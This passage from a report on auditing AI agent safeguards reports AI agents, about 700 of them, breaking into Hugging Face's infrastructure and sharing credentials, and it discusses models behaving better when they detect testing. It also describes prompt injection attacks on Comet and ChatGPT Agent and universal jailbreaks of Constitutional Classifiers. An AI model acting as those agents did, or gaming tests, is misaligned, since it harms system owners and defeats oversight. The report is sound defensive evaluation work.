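| A change to the card recorded for the order | The agent's payment key alone | Refused |
| A higher refund limit for the agent | The agent's payment key alone | Refused |

The successful payment matters because a mistyped order number or an expired key would also make the payment service reject every request, and the boundary would appear to work. When the same request succeeds with a supervisor's permission, the auditors know that the service refused the earlier one because that permission was missing. The HTTP 400 errors on OpenAI's rebuilt server came without such a comparison.

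The other refusals show whether the limit protects the money or only blocks one way of taking it. If the agent can change the card recorded for an order, it can send a small refund to a stranger while obeying the rule that refunds go to the recorded card. The table is also incomplete, because the auditors can test only the actions and routes they thought to list. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection on 9 July, but the route that mattered went through a server set up for another purpose.

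### Why a model's refusal is not a boundary

Tests through the inbox cannot show whether a boundary exists if the agent declines every forbidden refund, because two things have to happen before an email leads to such a refund:

P(forbidden refund) = P(model requests it) × P(software permits it, given the request)

If the model never requested a refund, the auditor has learned nothing about the second factor. Where no boundary exists, that factor is 1, and the retailer depends entirely on the model's judgement. The auditor can measure the second factor alone by submitting the request directly, without the model.

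The July incident shows how unreliable refusals can be as protection. Some agents read the message board and declined to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical", but about 700 others joined in. One agent paused because it doubted that it had permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but it continued after another agent posted "GO". Agents shared credentials and methods on the board, so one agent's discovery could help many others, and the refusals gave Hugging Face little protection.

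OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and system prompt from its products. This would be a large improvement, but it affects only how often a model tries. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 emails a month and requests a forbidden refund once per 1,000 emails. Without a boundary, the retailer loses money ten times a month. A hundredfold improvement reduces that to about once every ten months, but an attacker can shorten the wait by sending many more emails.

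The audit report should still record a refusal as evidence about the model, because a refusal can prevent harm that no software rule covers, such as a rude or misleading reply to a customer. The report should list refusals separately from the boundary tests, because only refusals depend on which model the retailer uses.

### KedgeFlow's tests without a model

*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) tested the kind of boundary the refund agent needs. In its design, an agent can propose an action but has no credentials to carry it out. A trusted component checks the proposal and issues a signed permission for one exact action. A separate gateway compares the agent's request with the permission, marks the permission as used and only then sends the request to the target system.

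The researchers ran twelve deterministic boundary tests in October 2026. A script played the part of a compromised agent and sent the same requests each time. The gateway rejected unauthorised and altered requests before it used up the permission. In the refund example, this would stop an agent approved to refund €900 to one card from sending the money to another.

Further tests examined whether an agent could use a permission more than once. The researchers tried to claim each of 82 permissions 80 times, making 6,560 attempts in all, and exactly one attempt per permission succeeded. When 32 calls reached the gateway at once, only one had an effect on the simulated target. In another test, the gateway's response was lost, and the agent retried because it could not tell whether the action had taken place. The gateway did not send the request again. A retailer would want the same behaviour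 when a payment service times out, since an agent that retries could otherwise pay a customer twice.

A script carried out the attacks, with no AI model involved. This helps when testing the gateway, because the script always sends the forbidden request and another team can repeat the test exactly. But the results do not show how often a real model would send such requests. The script also cannot look for a route that its programmers did not foresee, whereas OpenAI's agents did look for one.

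The test system was much simpler than a company's production system. It ran on one computer, with a simulated target and artificial login and approval data. He and Yu tried to bypass the gateway by three routes, but they did not test whether a company could close every route to a real system. They list the kinds of route an owner would have to find, including remote sessions, administrators' programs and access keys that an agent inherits from another process.

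In one test, the researchers gave the system a deliberately permissive policy, and it authorised an undesirable action. The gateway had enforced the policy correctly, but the policy was bad, so better enforcement would not have prevented the action. The retailer's rule has a similar weakness. It requires approval only for refunds above €200, so an agent could refund a €900 order in five payments of €180 without asking anyone. Auditors who tested only whether the payment service enforced the written rule would report a pass. They should also report that the rule does not limit the total refund.

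### From a staging copy to production

Auditors often work on a staging copy, a duplicate of the system with no real customers. Mistakes there do little harm, so auditors can try actions that would be too dangerous in production. But a denial in staging is evidence about production only if the parts that produced it are the same in both. The staging copy might use a new payment key with a €200 limit, while the production key dates from before the retailer introduced limits. Or a nightly program on the production server might hold a second, unlimited key that the agent can read.

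The auditors can begin by comparing the two systems. They need the actual permissions of each key, the version and settings of the payment service, and a list of every other program that can issue refunds. Any difference is a reason not to apply the staging result to the other system.

They can then repeat a few of the tests in production without endangering customers. With the retailer's permission, an auditor places a €900 order with her own card and requests the refund using the agent's real payment key. No money moves if the boundary works, and if it fails, the refund goes to the auditor, who can return it. Tests that might delete orders or customer records are better left in staging, since an untested backup may not restore them.

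Even a production test goes out of date. According to OpenAI's technical report, production systems change quickly, and gaps can arise from human error or from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. The retailer could use a script to run the requests in the table every night and after any change to the payment service or its keys. This would show when a known limit had stopped working. The retailer would still need a person or an AI agent to search for routes that nobody has listed, such as the one through OpenAI's package server.

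## What an audit that finds nothing can show

A direct test of the payment service shows whether a known rule blocks a known request. Auditors also search for failures that nobody has listed. If they find none, the system may be sound, or they may have stopped too early or looked in the wrong places. In early 2025 Anthropic published the results of two trials of the same kind of safeguard, and only the first ended with a clean result.

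### Two trials of Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that screen users' questions to Claude and its answers, and block those on forbidden subjects. Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets a model to answer nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. A universal jailbreak worries Anthropic more than one leaked answer, because an untrained person would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon.

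*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, an invited bug bounty on a prototype. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of the second trial, a public demonstration of a later version.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
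| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight on chemical weapons |
| Success criterion | One method gets answers to all ten, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives | One method gets detailed answers to all eight |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case; two more participants got all eight answers by other means |

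Participants in the first trial submitted 113 reports, each of which could earn up to $15,000. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five.

The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude traffic. Anthropic says the later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. A safeguard that blocks nearly half of ordinary requests can pass an audit much more easily, just as a refund agent that never issued a refund would pass every test for forbidden refunds. An audit that finds nothing should therefore also report the share of legitimate requests that the system still handles.

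Apart from the difference in refusals, the later version used smaller classifiers and covered a narrower subject. Its participants could also check each answer with an automated grader, whereas most participants in the first trial learned which answers had passed only after submitting a report, and could then try once more. These differences make it impossible to say how much of the change in outcome came from the weaker filter. Real attackers would not have the automated grader, and Anthropic could update its classifiers during a real attack, which it chose not to do in the demonstration.

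The later version held for five days, and all four successful participants finished on the sixth or seventh. If Anthropic had planned a five-day trial, it would have reported no successful attacks on a system that someone could break within the week. Sharma and colleagues had already tested this version automatically with thousands of synthetic attacks. No attack method got the system to answer all ten of the test's questions. They took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks, but participants in the February demonstration later found one.

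Even the clean result for the prototype depended on a decision about scope. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. They excluded the report because the classifier had worked. This is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but a customer's system with the same software would also have released the extra tokens.

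### What happened to the successors

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four versions of the safeguard, each with eight target questions. The paper calls an attack high-risk if it answers more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and universal if it answers all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal among them |
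|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Screens each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Adds a cheaper first screening stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks while refusing only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. But the third version had also come through its bounty without a universal jailbreak, after nearly three times as many attempts. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's clean result was therefore misleading about what a determined expert could do, even though it accurately recorded what the participants found.

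Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that block dangerous requests about cybersecurity and other subjects. Before the release, an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on the model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write a demonstration of how to exploit one.

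Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this bypass as minor, because every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also stated on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. The bounty's result is consistent with the Amazon report, because the bounty was for universal jailbreaks and Amazon's method was narrow. The absence of a universal jailbreak did not show that the safeguards were impossible to bypass.

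A clean record can also depend on who judges the claims against it. Kovacs reports that after a researcher claimed another jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging a claim against its own product.

### The highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open

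Herley's argument still allows a clean result to put an upper limit on the failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out that limit for tests of AI models.

If the trials are independent and each has the same probability p of producing a failure, the chance that all n of them pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A high failure rate would make a clean result very unlikely. To find the limit, we look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

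(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 trials with no failures, p is about 0.57 per cent, or one failure in 174 trials. If the true rate were any higher, the test would find no failures less than 5 per cent of the time, so we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than this. Kaur uses 520 trials because AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 requests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut medical statisticians have used since the 1980s, gives nearly the same answer.

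A clean result does not rule out failure rates below the limit. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials would still have about a 59 per cent chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of passing a test of 520 trials. If this were the refund agent, an attacker who sent 1,000 similar emails after the clean report would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden refund.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 trials find nothing | Chance that 2,100 trials find nothing | Trials needed to bring the chance below 5% |
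|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost 0 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |

The middle columns correspond to AdvBench and to the largest of eight published test sets that Kaur examined. The last column follows from the same formula. At a true failure rate of 1 per cent, 298 trials leave slightly more than a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures, and 299 leave slightly less. An ordinary test set is therefore large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, but none of the eight is large enough to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 to the same standard.

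Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes more data than showing that one system's rate is below a given limit. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. A retailer could therefore have good evidence that its agent fails less than 1 per cent of the time and still not know whether a competitor's agent is safer.

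### How far a clean result should change the odds

An upper limit takes no account of how good the auditors were. A clean result from a method that nearly always finds serious flaws is more reassuring than one from a method that seldom does. Kaur expresses this with a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of a clean result under two hypotheses:

Λ = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]ⁿ

Here q1 is the probability that one run of the audit finds a failure if the system's risk is too high, q0 is the same probability if the risk is acceptable, and n is the number of independent runs. The numerator is the chance that the audit misses a dangerous system, and the denominator is the chance that it clears an acceptable one. We multiply the earlier odds that the system is dangerous by Λ to get the updated odds.

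In Kaur's example, one campaign by skilled attackers finds a failure in 90 per cent of dangerous systems and in 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds nothing, Λ is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or one-ninth. A reader who considered the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the odds at 1 to 9, a 10 per cent chance that the system is dangerous. Kaur gives the strength of this evidence as 3.17 bits, where one bit halves the odds. (Halving them 3.17 times is the same as dividing by nine.)

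Finding no failures on a fixed list of prompts is much weaker evidence when failures are rare. If a dangerous system fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000, finding no failures on 520 prompts gives a Λ of 0.77. That lowers a 50 per cent probability that the system is dangerous only to about 44 per cent. Roughly 4,400 such prompts without a failure would be needed to provide evidence as strong as that from the single campaign.

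A method with a high attack success rate can still be uninformative. Suppose a campaign finds a failure in 90 per cent of dangerous systems but also in 85 per cent of acceptable ones, perhaps because its judge counts harmless answers as failures. Five clean runs of this campaign provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one clean run of the better campaign. If the two rates were equal, Λ would be 1 and a clean result would provide no evidence.

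How small Λ has to be depends on how bad each wrong decision would be. If releasing a dangerous system would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the owner starts from even odds that the system is dangerous, those odds should fall to 1 to 100 before release. Two clean campaigns from Kaur's example bring them to 1 to 81, which is not quite enough, and a third brings them to 1 to 729.

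Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. If an audit uses 520 prompts to compare failure rates of 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a clean result provides 3.78 bits of evidence and one failure provides 2.77. Both results favour the lower rate here, because a system with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. The claim is about how often failures occur, so it gives the retailer no reason to take a verified €900 refund less seriously.

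### Why a hundred linked probes are one trial

All these calculations depend on n, and auditors can easily set it far too high. An expert who attacks the refund agent might send a hundred emails, changing each one in response to the agent's last reply. These emails all depend on one person's skills, ideas and blind spots. If she never thinks of putting instructions in an attachment, none of the hundred emails will test that. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would need a different attacker, or an automated attacker restarted with new random choices, and could carry nothing over from the first.

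Counting each email as a trial, rather than each campaign, makes a weak result look strong. A hundred independent trials without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 per cent, but the same formula gives 95 per cent for one trial. So after a single clean campaign, if nothing is known about the attacker's skill, the next campaign's chance of success could be almost anything. The two limits also aren't directly comparable, because the 3 per cent is a rate per email and the 95 per cent is a rate per campaign.

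The same problem affects the hundreds of thousands of attempts in Anthropic's trials. Counting each participant as one test is more realistic, although some may have shared ideas. None of the 183 participants in the first trial found a universal jailbreak, so the upper limit on the share of similar participants who would find one is about 1.6 per cent. In the public demonstration, one of 339 participants succeeded, or 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 183 participants would find none 58 per cent of the time. The prototype in the first trial may still have been harder to break, especially since participants spent more than twice as long on it on average, but the clean result alone is poor evidence of that.

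Test prompts can be linked too, even without an expert who adapts them, because their writers often reword a few originals. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. If the retailer's 500 planted emails are 50 originals in ten versions each, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The emails then provide about as much information as 263 independent ones. This is only an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the dependence for the final figure.

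Readers also need to know which unit a published figure counts. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had generated five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters too, but readers cannot calculate it because the report does not give the number of harmful responses.

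### Testing the audit on a system with known flaws

To calculate the likelihood ratio, auditors have to measure q1 on a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. They cannot infer it from an auditor's reputation. Kaur notes that AI developers routinely build models suitable for this purpose but almost never report the detection rate. Without that rate, no one can calculate how strong the evidence from a clean result is.

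The retailer could prepare 20 copies of the refund agent, each with one planted weakness, and mix them with ten copies that its engineers believe to be sound. The auditors would not know which copies were which. If they find the weakness in 16 of the 20 and report a false one in one of the ten, q1 is 0.8 and q0 is 0.1. A clean result on the real agent then gives a Λ of about 0.22, which lowers a 50 per cent suspicion to 18 per cent. With only 20 planted weaknesses, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 56 to 94 per cent, and at the lower end the suspicion would fall only to 33 per cent.

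Flaws that other people have already found can serve the same purpose. AgentXploit found and exploited about 59 per cent of the known flaws in the benchmark by Liang and colleagues. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of containing one such flaw, and the verifier never raises a false alarm. A run that finds nothing would lower that chance to about 29 per cent. A second such run would lower it by less than the formula suggests if AgentXploit tends to miss the same flaws each time.

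Anthropic's bounties had an imperfect control, since participants also attacked earlier versions of the safeguard under similar rules. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in the previous generation, so this method can find such jailbreaks. But if the production version had been just as easy to break per attempt, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about a third of the time. This calculation treats universal jailbreaks as independent discoveries, and finding none would be even more likely if attempts were linked. The high-risk attacks are slightly better evidence of improvement. At the old rate, participants would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The control is imperfect because Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty's rules between versions.

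Experts broke the third version outside the bounty. Their success shows that the bounty's detection rate depended on who took part and which tools they had, which a count of attempts could not reveal. A control that measures how often bounty participants find a flaw doesn't show how often a better-equipped attacker would find it.

As a control, Sharma and colleagues also gave a random tenth of the prompts from the first trial to a model without safety training. Only about 16 per cent produced a harmful answer with enough detail to count, probably because participants had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers. With both classifiers, the figure was 0.5 per cent. The classifiers made a large difference, but most of the attempts would have failed against an unprotected model. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of how hard the participants tested the classifiers.

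An audit's success at finding planted flaws can overstate its ability to find real ones. An engineer with an afternoon to plant 20 weaknesses will probably choose ones that are easy to build, and these may also be easy to find. The target model may also behave more cautiously when it recognises a test. The audit will then find fewer failures in it than in a control that does not react this way, and a clean result will be weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

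### Where the calculation can mislead

Kaur regards the mathematics as elementary, but it is harder to tell whether its assumptions hold for a particular audit. A model that recognises tests can also violate the assumption that trials are independent. If it behaves well in every trial because it detects that it is being tested, thousands of clean results all have the same cause, and more trials add no information about how it behaves in normal use.

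The rates in the examples are mostly assumptions. Developers have published few estimates of how often their models fail, and Kaur chose the figures of 90 and 10 per cent for the skilled campaign as illustrations. Kaur expects the exact percentages to change, but still expects existing test sets to be large enough for a failure rate of 1 per cent and far too small for one in 10,000. The rate for acceptable systems, q0, is especially hard to measure because someone first has to establish that a system is acceptable. An auditor who knows only an upper limit for q0 should use that limit, which gives the more cautious result.

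The most serious weakness is that the upper limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and real attackers can try others. If all 500 of the retailer's planted emails are in English and the agent is easier to mislead in Finnish, a clean result places no limit on how often Finnish emails would succeed. Attackers also look for the weakest point and use it repeatedly, so a failure that is rare in the test may be common in an attack.

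Kaur compared AdvBench and another well-known set of attack prompts with 9,089 questions from real conversations with chatbots. The attack prompts had a text similarity score of about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the real questions, so they do not represent ordinary use. It is unknown whether they represent real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. Kaur considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

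An auditor can make some of these assumptions visible by reporting more than the absence of failures. Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which AI developers describe their models and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how closely the trials were linked. For the refund agent, a usable report might state that 500 emails adapted from 50 originals produced no forbidden refund, that the same method found 16 of 20 planted weaknesses, and that the auditors tested only English emails without attachments.

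Better reporting is not enough for very rare failures. Kaur calculates that if a test is limited to 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of a given failure rate relative to a rate half as high when the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000. The owner then needs another kind of evidence. For example, the retailer can check in an afternoon whether the payment service rejects a €900 refund that no supervisor has approved, whereas it could send the refund agent emails for years without ruling out a failure that occurs once in a million.

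## Confirming a fix: ChatGPT Agent, Comet and WhatsApp

After a repair, auditors again hope to find nothing, but this time they already know one way in which the system failed, and often how frequently. What a clean retest is worth depends on what the auditors try, because people use the word "fixed" for at least four different states:

| State | Evidence for it | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
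| Fix announced | The owner's statement | The retailer reports that it has updated the agent |
| Original attack blocked | Enough clean repeats of the recorded attack | The planted email no longer leads to a refund |
| Variants blocked | Clean results with new attacks on the same weakness | Reworded emails, Finnish emails and attachments do not lead to a refund either |
| Root cause removed | A direct test or inspection of the part that allowed the failure | The payment service refuses every large refund that lacks a matching permission |

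The fix in the last entry removes the cause of the lost money but not the reason the email misled the model. An auditor who reports that a root cause is gone should therefore name the failure it caused. Three repairs from 2025 show how much the public evidence for a fix can vary.

### ChatGPT Agent: fixed within one business day

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access during the session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

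CAISI first thought other protections in the product made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says CAISI reported the attacks immediately and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI does not explain what it changed or say whether CAISI tried the attack again. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), refers readers to the companies' posts for details of the improvements and mentions no retest. The published evidence therefore shows only that OpenAI announced a fix. CAISI may have confirmed the fix privately. This would have taken little time, because an attack that still works half the time will fail five times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time.

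Even if the attack failed five times, testers would not know which part OpenAI had repaired. The attack path needed conventional software flaws as well as a hijacked model. Repairing the software would block this path even if someone hijacked the model, but if OpenAI had only made the model resist CAISI's hijacking attack, a different hijacking attack might still reach the same flaws. Testers can find out which repair was made by testing the software directly, just as the refund auditors send forbidden requests straight to the payment service.

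OpenAI describes a more thorough process for its safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, the UK's AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement. A good result on that set would show only that known attacks no longer worked, so AISI's new attacks in later rounds were the better test.

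AISI could still find universal jailbreaks towards the end, but these required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker's account. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. This is good evidence that attacks had become harder, but not that OpenAI had removed their cause.

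### Comet: an apparent fix and a renewed report

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can act in the user's accounts. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe how researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, planted instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant disclosed the user's email address and a one-time login code. With these, an attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account.

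Brave published the following sequence of events, all in 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave discovered the flaw and reported it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and introduced a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retested Comet and found the fix incomplete |
| 11 August | Brave gave Perplexity one week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | Brave tested again, and the flaw appeared to be fixed |
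| 20 August | Brave published its account |
| After publication | Brave found that Perplexity had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it again |

The retest on 28 July was valuable because it showed within a day that Perplexity's first fix had failed. The test on 13 August was less reliable. Brave does not say how many attempts it made or how the later attacks differed from the original, so readers cannot tell whether the August test was too short, covered too few variants, or preceded a change in Comet. Brave also has a commercial interest in its competitor's flaws, although it did report the apparent fix, which reflected well on Perplexity.

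Chaikin and Sahib attribute the flaw to Comet's design, which gave part of the web page to the model without separating it from the user's instructions. They recommend treating all page content as untrusted, checking each proposed action against the user's request, and requiring the user to confirm sensitive actions such as sending an email. If the browser itself enforced that requirement, a new version of the planted comment could not remove it.

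On 1 October Brave reported another Comet flaw, in which instructions reached the assistant through screenshots. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) lists no fix before publication on 21 October, and the software developer Willison (2025) noted that it was unclear whether Perplexity had dealt with it. The flaw suggests that Comet's assistant still could not reliably distinguish its user's instructions from an attacker's, although it does not show that the August repair failed, because these instructions arrived by a different route.

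Perplexity may not be able to remove that cause completely. OpenAI has trained the model in its Atlas browser against automated attacks, but prompt injection will probably remain a long-term problem for agents, according to Digital Watch's *Atlas agent mode fortifies OpenAI’s ChatGPT security*. An auditor can more realistically confirm that a misled agent can no longer do much damage.

### How many clean retests are enough?

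Suppose a planted email used to produce a forbidden refund in 5 per cent of runs, and the retailer's repair has no effect at all. The chance that ten retests find nothing is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Auditors who stopped after ten clean retests would therefore approve a useless repair about 60 per cent of the time. By the same formula that gives the limit for any clean result, they need 59 clean retests to bring this chance below 5 per cent, to 4.8 per cent, because 58 would leave it at 5.1 per cent.

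| Failure rate before the repair | Chance of ten clean retests if nothing changed | Clean retests needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the attack on ChatGPT Agent) | 0.1% | 5 |
| 28% (14 forbidden refunds in 50 runs) | 3.7% | 10 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The system could still fail at a lower rate even if every retest passes. If the repair had reduced the failure rate from 5 to 1 per cent, all 59 retests would pass 55 per cent of the time. The old rate is also uncertain. If the auditors measured it as five failures in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 1.6 per cent, and they would need about 180 clean retests to rule out an unchanged rate.

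Trying several repairs makes it more likely that a useless one will seem to work by chance. If the retailer tries three useless repairs and the auditors retest each one ten times, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will seem to work. The audit report should therefore list every repair and retest, including the failures.

The auditors can reduce the risk of a misleading retest by keeping a copy of the unrepaired agent and sending it the same emails. If that copy fails 5 per cent of the time, it has a 95 per cent chance of issuing at least one forbidden refund in 59 runs. If neither version issues one, the auditors should suspect that something besides the repair has changed, such as the provider's model.

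Testing variants of the email takes many more runs. Suppose the auditors write 20 versions and try each one three times. Those 60 runs would be enough to test one email, but not to test each version. If one version still worked half the time, three attempts would miss it in 12.5 per cent of cases, and if it worked 5 per cent of the time, they would miss it in 86 per cent. Testing every version 59 times would take 1,180 runs. If the fix is a limit in the payment service, the auditors can test it with a few direct requests and use the emails mainly to learn about the model.

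### Attackers who adapt to the repair

Variants that auditors write in advance are still a fixed test, whereas a real attacker can study the repaired system and change the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that jailbreak and prompt injection defences which had passed fixed tests failed against attackers who adapted to them.

Newer tests have found the same weakness. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an AI model rewrote prompt injections to get past ten defences. One defence, PIGuard, screens text for injections. It blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 per cent of the adaptive attacks succeeded. The attacking model had only a few attempts, so someone with more time might do better.

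*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0 per cent of the time against defences that had done well against fixed attacks. This figure is a worst case, because the researchers used the most successful attack on each defence. They also tested a small model, and a larger one might resist better.

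The defences that held tended to be outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to try to get a model to reveal secrets. Every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked each reply before delivery let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Because the attacker learned from earlier rounds, this is weaker evidence than 15,000 independent trials would be. *AutoDojo* also found that some defences in the surrounding system protected against adaptive attacks.

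An adaptive attack may fail, however, simply because the attacker was unable to learn. *RAISED* (2026) describes a method of training models to resist prompt injection, and reports testing it with an automated attacker that received no feedback it could use to improve its attacks. The paper concludes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks. For the refund agent, the auditors could first run the automated attacker on the unrepaired copy. If it succeeds there, they know it can find this kind of flaw, and they can start its attack on the repaired agent from the emails that worked.

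### WhatsApp: two audits with a status for every finding

The most detailed of the three repair records concerns Private Processing, a WhatsApp service that lets an AI model summarise a user's messages. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, designed it so that nobody at Meta can read the messages. They go to an isolated, processor-protected environment on Meta's servers. Before sending anything, the user's phone checks a signed report that identifies the software running there.

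Meta hired two security firms to audit the service before its launch. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, present the results of 115 person-days of work by NCC Group. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, present those of Trail of Bits, whose consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the audit. Both firms checked Meta's repairs and gave each finding a status:

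| Severity | NCC Group: fixed | NCC Group: open or accepted | Trail of Bits: resolved | Trail of Bits: partly resolved | Trail of Bits: unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Informational | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 8 |

Meta accepted the risk of four of NCC Group's five remaining findings and was still working on the fifth. *Writing Help*, from heise online, reports 49 vulnerabilities by adding the two audits' totals, which counts some flaws twice.

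Trail of Bits and NCC Group both found that the phone accepted the list of security updates a server reported for its processor without checking it against the chip maker's certificate. Trail of Bits rated this flaw high severity and NCC Group rated it low risk, partly because NCC Group's rating includes how difficult a flaw is to exploit, while Trail of Bits reports difficulty separately. An owner who promised to fix all high-severity findings would have had to fix this one under Trail of Bits's rating but not under NCC Group's.

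Both firms confirmed that the phone now makes the comparison. A reviewer can check this by reading the code, because the comparison works the same way on every connection, but reading a model's code is not enough to confirm that it will ignore a planted email.

Two of Trail of Bits' high-severity findings were only partly resolved. First, outsiders cannot rebuild all of the server software from public code to check that it matches what Meta runs. Second, a user's phone could not tell whether a processor belonged to Meta, so an attacker with a key from another processor of the same type might have been able to imitate Meta's server.

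Meta planned to address the processor problem with a public log of its processors. In April, NCC Group marked a closely related finding "not fixed" but expected the plan to solve it completely. Trail of Bits later reviewed what Meta had built and called the flaw partly resolved, because the log does not prove where a processor came from or that nobody has tampered with it. Meta considers the protection sufficient. The finished version may have differed from the plan NCC Group saw, which is a good reason not to mark a finding as fixed based only on a plan.

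A finding can be marked "fixed" even though its cause remains. NCC Group found that someone who joined a group chat late could plant a message that made another member's summary include a link. If that member clicked it, earlier messages that the newcomer was not supposed to see could go to the newcomer's server. Meta made links in summaries unclickable, so a click could no longer send out private messages, and NCC Group marked the finding as fixed. The weakness in the model remained, so a planted message might still distort the summary. NCC Group advised Meta to keep links in summaries unclickable in future versions.

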